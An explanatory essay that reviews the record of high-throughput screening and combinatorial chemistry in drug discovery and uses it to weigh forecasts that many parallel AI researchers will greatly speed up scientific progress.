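# High-throughput and automated experiments: what parallel science promised and what it delivered

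## What is high-throughput science, and why is its record evidence about AI?

High-throughput science means running one kind of experiment many times, quickly and cheaply, with machines doing most of the handling. Throughput is the number of experiments, compounds or samples a laboratory handles per unit of time or money. Drug companies took up the approach in the 1980s to look for new medicines, and genome centres, structural biologists and materials laboratories later built their own versions. They generally expected that more experiments would bring more discoveries, and that more discoveries would bring more medicines and products.

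Some writers on artificial intelligence predict that very large numbers of AI systems, working as researchers and directing many experiments at once, will fit decades of science into a few years. Nobody can test that prediction directly yet, but laboratories have already gone through several episodes in which one step of research became hundreds to millions of times cheaper, and we can examine the results.

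### How a laboratory multiplies an experiment

Miniaturising an experiment means using less material, automating it means having a machine do the work, and parallelising it means running many copies at once. Drug researchers do all three on a microplate, a plastic tray small enough to hold in one hand, with rows of tiny wells that each serve as a test tube. The common formats have 96, 384 or 1,536 wells. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, a test in a 96-well plate typically uses 100 to 200 microlitres (millionths of a litre) of liquid, and a test in a 1,536-well plate uses 2 to 10. Roughly two teaspoons of liquid can therefore fill either plate, but the 1,536-well plate gives sixteen times as many results. At a volume of 2 microlitres, a dispensing error of a fifth of a microlitre is 10%, which is why people with hand-held pipettes cannot do this work.

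*Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) describes a typical case, a search for compounds that act on the histamine H1 receptor, a protein on the surface of cells. Researchers engineer cells to carry both the receptor and aequorin, a jellyfish protein that gives off light when calcium rises inside the cell. Machines dispense these cells into the 1,536 wells, 6 microlitres to a well, add the compounds and move the plate to a light detector. A flash means a compound has switched the receptor on. Some wells serve as controls, holding either no drug or a known dose of histamine. If the gap between the two kinds of control is too small compared with the scatter in the readings, the laboratory runs the plate again.

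A laboratory can process up to 200 plates a day in this way, or about 300,000 wells if each plate has 1,536. A full campaign can test several million molecules in several weeks. Pereira and Williams (2007), in *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening*, trace the method at the drug company Pfizer to 1986, when its scientists took a set-up for testing fermentation broths and replaced the broths with solutions of synthetic compounds. These early tests used plates with only 96 wells and 50 to 100 microlitres per test.

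A company's library is the collection of compounds it keeps for such tests. Testing the whole library is a brute-force search, in which researchers fix a very large set of candidates beforehand and try them all. The alternative is directed iteration, in which they use the results of each round of experiments to choose the next.

### Parallel and serial work

Two experiments can run in parallel if neither depends on the result of the other, as with tests in separate wells of a plate. Work is serial when one step has to wait for another. The reason can be logical, as when a chemist can't fix a fault in a molecule until a test reveals it. It can also be physical, because cells take time to divide and a study that follows patients for two years can't finish sooner. Adding robots gets through a queue of parallel tests faster, but it doesn't shorten either kind of waiting.

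Computer scientists put the consequence into a formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on work that a laboratory can speed up *s* times, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If the faster work took up half of the project's time, even a millionfold gain does not quite double the overall pace, and if it took up nine-tenths, the overall gain is at most tenfold. The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but supporters of high-throughput methods hoped that a wider search might also find better candidates, which would fail less often in the slow steps that follow.

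### From a disease idea to an approved drug

Much of the evidence comes from drug development. A project starts with a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that researchers believe matters in a disease and that a drug could act on. Researchers often identify targets from genetic evidence. Hughes and colleagues give the example of NaV1.7, a channel involved in pain signalling. Some mutations in it leave people insensitive to pain, while others make them oversensitive. Researchers then try to validate the target, for instance by breeding mice that lack the gene for it to see what changes.

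The next step is to find a hit, a compound that shows activity in a first test and again on retesting. Chemists make variants of the most promising hits until they have a lead, a compound good enough to be worth improving into a drug candidate. Improving the lead, called lead optimisation, is slow because a drug needs many properties at once. It must act strongly on the target and weakly on everything else, dissolve, get from the gut into the blood, and stay there long enough to work.

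Hughes and colleagues describe a project that illustrates this. The first hits acted on the intended receptor, but they also blocked 30 of 63 other receptors and transporters by more than half. The chemists suspected that a chemical group shared by all the hits was responsible, and they obtained more selective compounds by changing it. Some of these acted on hERG, a channel the heart needs for its rhythm, and too little reached the blood when rats took them by mouth. Further changes produced a compound with much less effect on hERG. Over 40% of an oral dose reached the circulation in rats, and about 80% did in dogs. This was directed iteration, and it was largely serial because the chemists found the later faults only after fixing the earlier ones.

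A compound that survives becomes a preclinical candidate. Before any person takes it, researchers test it for damage to genes, for toxicity in animals, and for unexpected effects on major body systems, such as the heart and circulation and the nervous system (Physiology News). Trials in people follow in three phases. Phase I gives the drug to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to study safety and dose. Phase II gives it to patients with the disease, commonly up to a few hundred, for a first look at whether it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether to approve it for sale.

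Hughes and colleagues put the whole path at 12 to 15 years and more than $1 billion. According to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*, one or two of every 10,000 initial compounds win approval, and a drug that enters phase I has about a 10% chance. Drugs fail in trials mainly because they do not work or are not safe, and a test on a plate of engineered cells does not directly measure efficacy or safety. If a screening campaign takes several weeks, making it instantaneous would save only those weeks in a project of more than a decade. Any larger benefit has to come from better compounds or better targets.

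### Three levels of measurement

Whether a high-throughput method "worked" depends on which of three levels one measures. The lowest is the cost per operation, such as the price of testing one compound. The middle level is intermediate outputs, or what a research step produces directly. The highest is end outcomes, the results the research is meant to achieve.

| Field | Cost per operation | Intermediate output | End outcome |
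|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | Testing one compound | Hits and leads | Approved drugs, better health |
| Genome sequencing | Reading one genome | Sequences, links between genes and diseases | Better diagnosis, treatment and health |
| Protein structures | Solving one structure | Structures | Medicines that depended on them |
| Materials research | Making and testing one sample | Candidate materials | Materials in commercial use |

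A gain at one of these levels may not carry over to the next. Cheaper tests may produce more hits, some of them spurious. In the aequorin test, fewer than 0.5% of compounds appear to switch a receptor on, while 2 to 3% appear to block it. Part of the difference arises because blockers show up as missing light, and so do compounds that merely spoil the signal. Hughes and colleagues add that almost everyone who has worked with frozen libraries can describe a potent hit that lost its activity when chemists made the compound again. A count of unchecked hits therefore overstates the number of useful ones.

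A genuine hit may still prove useless in practice. Its value depends on the test's predictive validity, which is how strongly candidates' test scores correlate with their performance in the end use. If blocking the target does nothing for the disease, even a compound that blocks it perfectly will fail as a treatment, and a larger library will only supply more such compounds. Later stages have limits too, since ten times as many leads do not bring ten times as many patients willing to join trials or ten times the money to fund them.

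End outcomes are the most important level and the hardest to interpret. They arrive late. On the figures above, a drug project that began in 2015 would reach the market between 2027 and 2030. They also have many causes. The number of new drugs depends on regulation, the price of trials and how many of the easier diseases already have good treatments. A flat count therefore does not prove that screening contributed nothing, because the count might have fallen without it.

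### The forecast

The best-known statement of the optimistic view for biology is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could deliver "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He means a "virtual biologist" rather than a better tool for analysing data. It would perform all the tasks of a human biologist, including designing experiments and running them through laboratory robots or human assistants.

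Amodei's argument rests on how he thinks biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which he takes as a sign that they come from skill rather than random search. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used as a general gene-editing tool. He also thinks most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them in parallel.

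Amodei's forecast accounts for serial limits. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human studies years, and he accepts that researchers must repeat some experiments an "irreducible" number of times. He is therefore very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work and detecting a small benefit takes huge studies. Drugs with large effects could get through trials in about a year, he argues, citing the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines, which took nine months to approve.

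Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a broader claim about technology as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that "a century of technological progress in a decade" is "more likely than not" if AI development continues without a collective decision to slow down. The calculation uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

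*g* = *α* · *S*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* the amount of research effort, *A* the current level of technology, and *α* a constant. The exponent *β*, set at 2.4, reflects how progress gets harder as the easier ideas run out. The exponent *λ*, set at 0.75, accounts for losses from working in parallel, such as when researchers duplicate each other's work. With that value, a hundred times as many researchers make research only about thirty times faster. On these assumptions, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold once AI systems match the combined research effort of humans.

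The equation treats thinking as the only input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that serial experiments, human trials and scarce equipment would slow progress, but offers several replies. Mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if medicine did not. With so much thinking available, researchers could plan each physical experiment very carefully. People under AI direction could run more experiments, often in parallel, and robots could later take over from them. A footnote also considers a less favorable assumption, in which researchers do the parallel tasks first and extra effort then helps less and less. Under that assumption, the ten-million-fold increase raises the growth of technology from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, which is still about thirteen times faster. But the footnote says the case "no longer seems clear" once the growing difficulty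 of finding ideas is included again.

### The sceptical use of the record

Sceptics see the history of high-throughput science as a test of this forecast. Laboratories multiplied their experiments enormously, with the same hope. Yet the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a trend called Eroom's law, and the decline continued as screening became automatic. The sceptics argue that if a shortage of experiments had held medicine back, the trend should have turned. A vast population of AI researchers might likewise lower costs and improve intermediate outputs, but still have to wait for results from cells, animals and patients, as human researchers do. Amodei himself reports a related view among biologists, who say that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve their quality.

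Those who expect rapid progress can answer that screening robots let laboratories run more experiments but did not help researchers decide which ones to run. Most of the early programmes were brute-force searches. Amodei expects AI to choose experiments better, to learn enough from a first round to narrow the second, and to develop cell and animal models that predict more accurately what will happen in people. On that view, the closest precedents are recent projects in which software already makes some of the choices, such as self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm picks the next experiment and machines carry it out. The older cases are still relevant, but it matters a good deal whether each fell short because researchers chose their experiments badly or because they chose well enough and then had to wait.

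## What did combinatorial chemistry deliver?

Combinatorial chemistry joins a small set of chemical building blocks in every possible combination, so a few reactions give a very large number of compounds. Drug companies wanted it because their screening robots could test compounds much faster than chemists could make them. György Dormán, a chemist who used to work for the compound supplier ComGenex, writes in *The rise, fall and revival of combinatorial chemistry* (Nachrichten aus der Chemie, 2022) that a traditional chemist could provide only 40 to 50 new compounds a year. Genome research also seemed likely to supply 1,000 to 3,000 new drug targets, and companies would need compounds to test against each.

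### Millions of compounds from a hundred reactions

The method grew out of solid-phase synthesis, which Bruce Merrifield introduced in 1963 for making peptides, or short chains of amino acids. The chemist attaches the first amino acid to tiny insoluble resin beads, then adds a large excess of the second. Each added amino acid carries a protecting group, so only one can join each chain per step. The chemist rinses away the excess, removes the protecting group and adds the next amino acid. A final chemical treatment cuts the finished peptides off the beads. Because the growing chain stays on the bead, rinsing replaces the laborious purification otherwise needed after each step.

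This still gave one peptide at a time. Around 1980 Árpád Furka, a chemist in Budapest, began looking for a way to make every possible peptide of a given length. As Furka recounts in *Combinatorial Chemistry*, his first idea was to add all 20 amino acids to the beads at once. But some amino acids react more readily than others, and these differences multiply with each unit added. If one attached twice as readily as another, five-unit chains made only of the first would outnumber those made only of the second by 32 to 1 (2^5).

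In 1982 he found a way around this, now called split-and-mix synthesis. It repeats three operations:

1. Divide the beads into equal portions, one for each building block.
2. Attach a different building block to each portion.
3. Mix all the portions together again.

One round with 20 amino acids produces 20 kinds of bead. After the beads are mixed and divided again, each portion contains all 20 kinds, so the second round produces 400 two-unit chains, and the third 8,000 three-unit chains. In general, *b* building blocks over *n* rounds take *b* × *n* reactions and give *b*^*n* compounds. With 20 building blocks and five rounds, 100 reactions give 20^5, or 3.2 million, compounds. Making each compound separately would take 16 million reactions, or about 44,000 years at one reaction a day. The amino acids no longer compete, because each vessel holds only one of them and the chemist can add as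 much as the reaction needs.

A bead passes through only one vessel in each round, so it ends up carrying many copies of a single compound. But the amount is very small, and nobody knows which compound it is. Furka, Sebestyén and colleagues (1991), in *General method for rapid synthesis of multicomponent peptide mixtures*, demonstrated the method with two modest libraries, of 27 and 180 peptides.

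### Finding the active compound

Suppose a mixture of 3.2 million peptides blocks a target. Chemists can find the responsible peptide with what Furka called a back-searching strategy and others later called iteration. They leave out the final mixing step, which gives 20 pools of 160,000 peptides, each pool with a different amino acid in the last position. They test the pools and keep the last amino acid of the most active one. Then they remake the library with that amino acid fixed and the fourth position separated into 20 pools of 8,000 peptides each. Three more rounds lead to a single sequence.

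That takes only 100 tests, but they come in five batches, each of which requires the previous batch's results and a fresh synthesis. So although the compounds were made in parallel, identifying the useful one was partly serial. The search can also go wrong because each peptide makes up a tiny fraction of a pool of 160,000, so a pool of many weakly active peptides can look better than a pool with one excellent peptide.

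Chemists can identify an active peptide by taking it from its bead and reading its sequence directly. But peptides rarely make good pills, since the gut breaks them down. In the early 1990s chemists extended combinatorial chemistry to small molecules, beginning with the benzodiazepines, the family that includes Valium. Small molecules have no sequence to read, so identifying the active ones required complicated extra work.

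### The promise

In 1996 Joseph Mollica, the head of Pharmacopeia, a company that made combinatorial libraries, predicted that chemists would go from making tens of new compounds a year to nearly 100,000, at a fraction of the cost. By the usual estimate, output per chemist rose about 800-fold. Starting from Dormán's figure of 40 to 50 compounds a year, that would mean 32,000 to 40,000, so his forecast for the number of compounds was too high but not wildly wrong.

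Executives also promised faster medicines. In January 2000, Glaxo Wellcome chairman Richard Sykes presented his company's merger with SmithKline Beecham to the press in New York. According to Pink Sheet's *Drug Development Time Is Five Years From Target To NDA*, he said that combinatorial chemistry would produce a lead within three months of choosing a promising target, and that the drug could be submitted to regulators within five years. He also said Glaxo had made as many as 1.68 million chemicals in two weeks. Tadataka Yamada, who ran research at SmithKline Beecham, said the new investment would "bring the discovery process to its knees" and claimed a two-year saving in finding the right chemical for a target.

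In a BMJ editorial, *A revolution in drug discovery*, Beeley and Berger (2000) wrote that new techniques and a changing culture had already greatly shortened the time from discovery to market. They gave the example of BMS-201038, a cholesterol-lowering compound from Bristol-Myers Squibb, and noted that several new drugs had quickly reached phase II trials.

BMS-201038 became a drug, but slowly. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Product is Aegerion Pharmaceuticals' first approved drug* traces it to the mid-1990s, when Bristol-Myers Squibb was developing it to compete with statins, the standard cholesterol drugs. The company gave the rights to the University of Pennsylvania in 2003. ChEMBL's *New Drug Approvals 2012* records that the FDA approved it, under the name lomitapide, in December 2012 for a rare inherited form of high cholesterol. It carries a warning about liver damage. One drug can't establish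 how long development takes on average, but this one shows why Beeley and Berger were wrong to infer that drugs that entered phase II quickly would also reach the market quickly. Sykes's five years did not become normal either. In 2011, Hughes and colleagues still put the whole path at 12 to 15 years.

### Why the big libraries disappointed

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist, recalls in the magazine Chemistry World that very little came out of the giant libraries. A smaller share of their compounds were hits than in the collections that companies' own chemists had built over the years. He gives no figures, and neither does Dormán, who reports the same low hit rates. But Dormán worked for one of the leading suppliers of these libraries, so he had little reason to exaggerate their faults. The two accounts also agree on most of the causes.

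Many of the compounds were impure. A reaction that works well with one building block may be incomplete with another, and chemists who made compounds by the hundred thousand could not purify and check each one. A well might therefore contain leftover starting material or an unwanted by-product besides the labelled compound. If an impurity caused the activity, the activity disappeared when chemists remade the labelled compound in pure form. Lowe says that poor purity meant few hits held up on retesting. Suppliers also delivered compounds as mixtures, several to a well, and at first advertised this as an advantage.

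By 2000 most laboratories had switched to parallel synthesis, in which each compound has its own vessel. This gave them purer compounds of known identity, but a thousand compounds now needed a thousand vessels. Split-and-mix had been so attractive because it needed far fewer.

Even when pure, many of the molecules had the wrong properties for a drug. Each round of synthesis adds another piece, so the products quickly become heavy. The popular reactions that join several components in one step tended to give what Lowe called "large, ugly structures". Many compounds were also flat and greasy, and according to Dormán could not cross cell membranes.

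Chemists responded by filtering libraries on a computer before making them. A common filter was Lipinski's rule of five, which uses limits on properties such as weight and greasiness to help predict whether the body will absorb a compound taken by mouth. The rule is only a guide. *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades* (Newman and Cragg, 2020) cites a list of 26 drugs approved between 1981 and 2011 that break it, all based on structures from nature.

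The libraries also contained far less variety than their size suggested. Most suppliers used the same few easy reactions, so they sold similar compounds. Lowe describes an early phase in which chemists set out to "make every amide of every piperazine", attaching one common type of chemical group to one common type of ring. Even ten thousand such compounds share a core, and if that core does not fit the target, most of them will fail together. Kodadek (2011), in *The rise, fall and reinvention of combinatorial chemistry*, argued that useful libraries would need compounds with different skeletons, more three-dimensional shapes and better behaviour in the body that were still simple to make from cheap materials, and he did not expect this to be easy.

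Companies could report progress before any drug had succeeded. Those that sprang up around the technology sold their libraries on size, and buyers feared missing out on something their competitors had. Sykes could quote 1.68 million chemicals to the press as soon as his chemists had made them, but finding out how many were useful would take years. Judging libraries by size encouraged the simple, repetitive chemistry that made them poor.

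Most of these faults lay in the choice of compounds, which supports those who expect AI to do better by choosing experiments well. Chemists in the 1990s made what was easy to make rather than what was likely to work. But this was not simply carelessness, because they learned which properties mattered partly from the failures of large libraries. Any better method of choosing compounds in 1992 would also have needed a way to get that knowledge.

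### Counting the drugs

David Newman and Gordon Cragg, both formerly of the US National Cancer Institute, have tracked where approved drugs come from. In *Natural products as sources of new drugs over the last 25 years* (2007), which covers January 1981 to June 2006, they could identify only one drug discovered from scratch through combinatorial chemistry. Their 2020 review extends the period to September 2019 and includes 1,881 approved drugs and vaccines worldwide. In it they count two such drugs, one of which they call "a little speculative".

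The two are sorafenib and ataluren. The FDA approved sorafenib, a Bayer drug, for kidney cancer in 2005, and *Mixture-Based Combinatorial Libraries from Small Individual Peptide Libraries* also calls it the first drug identified by combinatorial methods. The European Union approved ataluren in 2014. Newman and Cragg sometimes add a third, the cancer drug vemurafenib, approved in 2011, because its makers used fragment screening, which they describe as a variation on combinatorial chemistry. In fragment screening, researchers look for very small molecules that bind weakly to a target and then build them up into larger ones.

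Long development times do not explain such a low number. Chemists made the first small-molecule libraries in the early 1990s and had largely given up on giant ones by the end of the 2000s. At 12 to 15 years per drug, compounds from the 1990s should have reached the market between about 2004 and 2014, well within the period of the review. The count could still be too low because it depends on companies publishing how they found a drug, but even several times as many drugs would be a small return on the investment.

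Newman and Cragg are specialists in natural products, and their wider figures need some care because they depend on how drugs are classified. Their categories include unaltered natural products, derivatives of natural products, and wholly synthetic drugs. Two looser categories cover synthetic drugs whose active part comes from a natural product and drugs that mimic a natural substance. Of 185 small-molecule cancer drugs approved since 1981, 62 (33.5%) are natural products or their derivatives. Adding the 58 drugs in the looser categories raises the share to 64.9%. Most kinase inhibitors fall into these looser categories because they compete with ATP, a molecule found in every cell, although many chemists would call them plainly synthetic. The combinatorial count does not depend on these categories.

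The libraries may also have kept companies from finding some drugs. *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery* describes how many large drug companies closed their natural-product programmes during the 1990s and early 2000s. Some also sold or disbanded their collections of extracts. One reason was that managers believed combinatorial compounds would suit automated screening better, though there were others, such as repeatedly finding the same substances. Nobody knows how many drugs the closed programmes would have found.

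Counting drugs by origin also leaves out any help combinatorial chemistry gave to drugs that began elsewhere. Newman and Cragg say that chemists have used combinatorial techniques to optimise many recently approved drugs, and that the method is "without par" for improving an active skeleton once researchers have one. They do not quantify this benefit, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because chemists would probably have improved many of the same compounds by older methods, only more slowly.

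### What survived

Improving known compounds became the method's main use. A chemist with a promising core might try eight groups at one position and twelve at another, giving 96 compounds, enough to fill a standard plate. Changing one position at a time would take only 19 compounds, but it could miss a group that works well only alongside a particular partner. The chemist uses the results from each plate to choose the next set, and testing many compounds in parallel can reduce the number of rounds.

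BioCentury's *Reinventing chemistry* reports that medicinal chemists in almost all drug discovery companies now make 10 to 100 compounds at a time. Newman and Cragg see a lasting move to focused libraries of between 100 and about 3,000 compounds, many with features borrowed from natural products. Dormán says, however, that "combinatorial" became a taboo word and that companies relabelled the work "high-throughput synthesis".

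Giant mixtures returned in the 2010s as DNA-encoded libraries. Chemists again divide and mix, but with each building block they also attach a short piece of DNA that identifies it, so every finished molecule carries a tag that records how it was made. Using 1,000 building blocks in each of three rounds gives a billion compounds from 3,000 coupling reactions. Researchers expose a target protein to the whole library, wash away whatever does not stick, then copy the remaining tags and read them with a DNA sequencer. The tags eliminate the slow rounds of back-searching, and because DNA can be copied, tiny amounts of each compound are enough.

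Drug Target Review's *From hype to hope* says the technique can cover between a billion and a hundred billion compounds, but cautions that it "remains to be seen" whether the larger scale will work better than earlier libraries did. The tags identify the compounds but don't make them more varied, and may even limit their variety, because chemists can use only reactions that leave the DNA intact. A compound that binds to a protein may not change what the protein does, so researchers have to remake the hits without their tags and test them properly. Lowe notes, however, that designers of the new libraries pay closer attention to molecular weight and polarity than their predecessors did.

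None of the combinatorial drugs that Newman and Cragg had found by September 2019 came from a DNA-encoded library. Chemists began using these libraries widely only in the 2010s, so 2019 was too early to judge them.

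## What did high-throughput screening deliver?

Drug companies had screening robots before combinatorial chemistry became popular, and they kept them after giving up on giant combinatorial libraries. The robots also tested compounds that company chemists had made one at a time over decades. The faults of combinatorial libraries therefore do not show whether screening itself worked.

By about 2010, screening a library against a protein cost roughly a tenth of what it had in the mid-1990s. It is harder to say what companies got for the money, because a screen supplies only the starting point of a drug project.

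### From a million compounds to a few leads

After choosing a target, researchers build an assay, a test that turns a compound's effect into something a machine can read, such as light. Before using it on a whole library, they check that it can distinguish active wells from inactive ones. From the control wells, with and without a known drug, they calculate a score called Z-prime:

*Z*′ = 1 − 3(*σ*₊ + *σ*₋) / |*μ*₊ − *μ*₋|

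Here *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the average readings of the two controls, and *σ*₊ and *σ*₋ are their standard deviations, which measure scatter. Suppose wells with histamine average 1,000 units of light with a standard deviation of 60, and wells without it average 100 with a standard deviation of 30. The averages are 900 units apart, and three standard deviations of each control add up to 270 units, so *Z*′ is 1 − 270/900, or 0.7. If both standard deviations doubled, *Z*′ would drop to 0.4. Laboratories commonly look for at least 0.5.

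A high score shows only that the assay separates its controls, so an assay could score 0.9 even if its target protein has nothing to do with the disease.

Screening robots test every compound, usually once and at a single concentration. Suppose researchers want compounds that block a target, and count a compound as active if its reading is more than three standard deviations below the average for inactive wells. If the readings for inactive compounds follow a bell curve, about 1 in 740 of them will fall below that cut-off by chance, or about 1,350 false hits in a library of a million.

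Compounds that interfere with the measurement are usually a bigger problem than random error. Some absorb light or glow, some clump into particles that trap proteins, and some react with almost any protein. At the histamine test's rate of 2 to 3%, a library of a million compounds would contain 20,000 to 30,000 apparent blockers, genuine or not.

Retesting removes most chance hits but few of these artefacts, because a compound that absorbs light will do so again. Researchers therefore run a counter-screen, which uses the same detection system without the target. Any compound that still changes the signal is suspect. They can also repeat the test with a different kind of readout. The table tracks an imaginary library of a million compounds, including 500 genuine blockers and 20,000 interfering compounds. It assumes that the counter-screen and the second readout each catch 95% of the interfering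 compounds that reach them, and that no genuine blockers are lost.

| Stage | Genuine | Interfering | Chance | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 500 | 20,000 | 1,350 | 21,850 |
| Retest | 500 | 20,000 | 2 | 20,502 |
| Counter-screen | 500 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,502 |
| Different readout | 500 | 50 | 0 | 550 |

About 2% of the compounds on the first list are genuine blockers, compared with 91% on the last list. Real campaigns also lose good compounds, because a cut-off strict enough to exclude noise excludes weakly active compounds too.

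Chemists obtain fresh samples of the hits, check their purity and measure how the effect changes with the dose. They sort the confirmed hits into families that share a core structure and drop those that are unstable, unselective or hard to modify. Several hundred hits may come down to a handful of families, one or two of which yield a lead. Waddell writes in *Antibacterial Med Chem* that screening a typical large company's collection against any target with a pocket for a small molecule will usually give at least a few workable hits, but that these generally act only at low micromolar concentrations. Chemists often want a drug to work at concentrations a hundred or more times lower, so most of the work of making it remains.

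### Why companies moved to isolated targets

Older drug searches were mostly phenotypic, meaning researchers tested compounds for an effect on whole cells, tissues or animals without first choosing a molecular target. McGee, who interviewed screening managers for the magazine *Drug Discovery & Development*, reports that many screening groups of the 1980s, including Pfizer's, grew out of such searches.

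In the 1990s companies turned to target-based screening, which tests compounds against a single isolated target. A purified protein is easier to dispense into tiny wells than living tissue, and it gives a more direct signal. Chemists also know which molecule they are trying to fit and can use its structure to improve a hit. With a phenotypic hit, they may not know how the compound works or whether it is simply a poison. The approach also suited the many new targets that companies expected from genome research.

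Target-based screening assumes that the target matters in patients and that changing that one molecule is enough to treat the disease, even though cells often have other ways to reach the same result. A compound that acts on the isolated protein must also reach it inside a living cell. A phenotypic test checks some of these assumptions at once, but only in the cells or animals used, which may be poor models of the human disease.

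### GSK's antibacterial programme

Scientists published the first complete bacterial genome in 1995, and several drug companies returned to antibiotics as a result. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) reports that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns over seven years. The company looked for genes that a range of harmful bacteria need to survive and that have no close human counterpart, so that a drug would be less likely to harm the patient.

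*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, counts 67 campaigns rather than 70 and reports that each tested up to 500,000 compounds. The programme may therefore have run more than 30 million tests. It produced 16 hits and five leads. Chemists optimised two of the leads, according to the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, but neither reached human trials.

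Other companies did no better. Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of research, reported that Pfizer got four leads from 62 campaigns. Scannell and colleagues cite a wider tally in which 34 companies ran more than 125 screens on 60 antibacterial targets, and none led to a credible drug candidate.

Antibacterial screening was an extreme case. According to Vallance, 7% of GSK's antibacterial campaigns produced a lead, against an industry average of 80% across all diseases. At the average rate, 70 campaigns would have produced 56 leads. However, a lead is only an intermediate output, and many leads in other fields also failed later.

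Scannell and colleagues mainly blame the use of isolated proteins. Bacteria have barriers that keep compounds out and pumps that expel those that get in, so a compound may block an enzyme in a well but never reach it in a living bacterium. Some genes that bacteria need in the laboratory may also matter less inside a patient. A speaker in the National Academies account blames the compound libraries, which companies had largely built around Lipinski's rules for oral drugs. Most antimicrobial drugs do not follow those rules.

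Screens on living bacteria do not seem to have done much better than screens on isolated proteins, which suggests that isolated proteins were not the whole problem. Only 6.5% of Pfizer's campaigns gave a lead, but this is weak evidence because the figure combines screens on enzymes and on whole cells. AMR.Solutions' *48015 0 antibacterial discovery is hard really really hard* (2024) describes a later screen of 48,015 compounds from Takeda, Eisai and other contributors against living, drug-resistant strains of *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The researchers confirmed two hits, and AMR.Solutions reports that neither was good enough to become a lead. Testing on whole bacteria can reject compounds that fail to enter the cell, but it cannot help if almost no compounds in the library can enter.

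Silver (2023), in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, criticises companies for responding to the decline in new antibiotics with genomics, high-throughput screening and combinatorial chemistry before working out which step was holding them back. Pompliano (2007), who had helped write up the GSK programme, came to a similar view in *Antibacterial discovery*. He argued that the difficulty was "not about the target", because heavy spending on new targets and screening had produced very few suitable leads.

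### A few hundred dyes and ten million compounds

Scannell and colleagues contrast these campaigns with the work of Gerhard Domagk, who tested dyes against streptococcal bacteria in the early 1930s, both in culture and in infected mice. In 1932 he found a dye that did nothing to the bacteria in culture but protected the mice, because the body converts it into its active form. Chemists improved it into Prontosil, the first of the sulfa drugs. A screen on an isolated enzyme or on bacteria in a dish would probably have missed the original dye.

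Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, guessed that Domagk had tested no more than several hundred dyes in mice, whereas screening modern libraries of about ten million compounds against isolated proteins had produced no antibiotic. Scannell and colleagues conclude that the mice were a far better test than the isolated proteins. They support this with a model that assumes a predictive validity for each method, but nobody has measured either value.

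Domagk's success is also a case picked with hindsight, and the comparison leaves out anyone who tested dyes on mice and found nothing. He needed a drug against one kind of bacterium, whereas GSK wanted new drugs that worked against many. Scannell and colleagues accept that this made GSK's task harder, but reply that the industry found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s using tests similar to Domagk's.

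Most of those antibiotics came from screening soil bacteria called actinomycetes, which make antibiotics. Nearly all the antibiotics in use when Lewis wrote dated from that period or derived from drugs that did. The early searches were also largely brute force, so brute force can work. But they had both a rich source of compounds and a realistic test, and it is unclear from the history how much each contributed. Eventually, researchers kept rediscovering known antibiotics, and new classes became too hard to pick out among them.

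### Where new drugs came from

Researchers have compared drug discovery methods across medicine by tracing the origins of first-in-class drugs, which work through a mechanism that no earlier drug used. By one count, 75 of the 259 drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008 were first in class. Fifty of those 75 were small molecules, of which 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based work, although the industry had concentrated on targets for much of the relevant period.

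Target-based work did better with follower drugs, which use a mechanism that an earlier drug established. It produced 83 of the 164 followers, compared with 30 from phenotypic screening. This fits the assumptions described above, because once one drug has helped patients by acting on a target, the next company no longer has to guess whether the target matters.

Scientists at the drug company Novartis later counted first-in-class approvals from 1999 to 2013 and reached the opposite balance.

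| Origin of first-in-class drugs | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules from target-based work | 17 | 45 |
| Phenotypic screening | 28 | 8 |
| Known compounds, with no target in mind | no separate category | 25 |
| Biologics | 25, in a category of their own | 33, within the target-based total of 78 |

The number of drugs credited to phenotypic screening falls from 28 to eight even though the second period contains all of the first, so the two teams must have defined the term differently. The Novartis scientists reserved it for tests of large numbers of compounds without regard to target. They put 25 drugs in a separate group because the discoverers of those drugs had started from a compound with known effects. They also included biologics, mostly proteins such as antibodies, in the target-based total.

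The longer period also matters, though the extra five years probably do not explain the whole rise from 17 to 45. Target-based methods came in around 1985, and the median target-based drug in the Novartis count took 20 years from the first publication of the underlying idea to approval, so many early products of these methods would have arrived too late for a count that ended in 2008. Without its 33 biologics, however, the longer count has at most 80 small molecules, 30 more than the shorter one. If the two teams agreed about every drug up to 2008, 28 of the 30 later ones would have to be target-based. It seems more likely that the teams also classified some of the earlier drugs differently.

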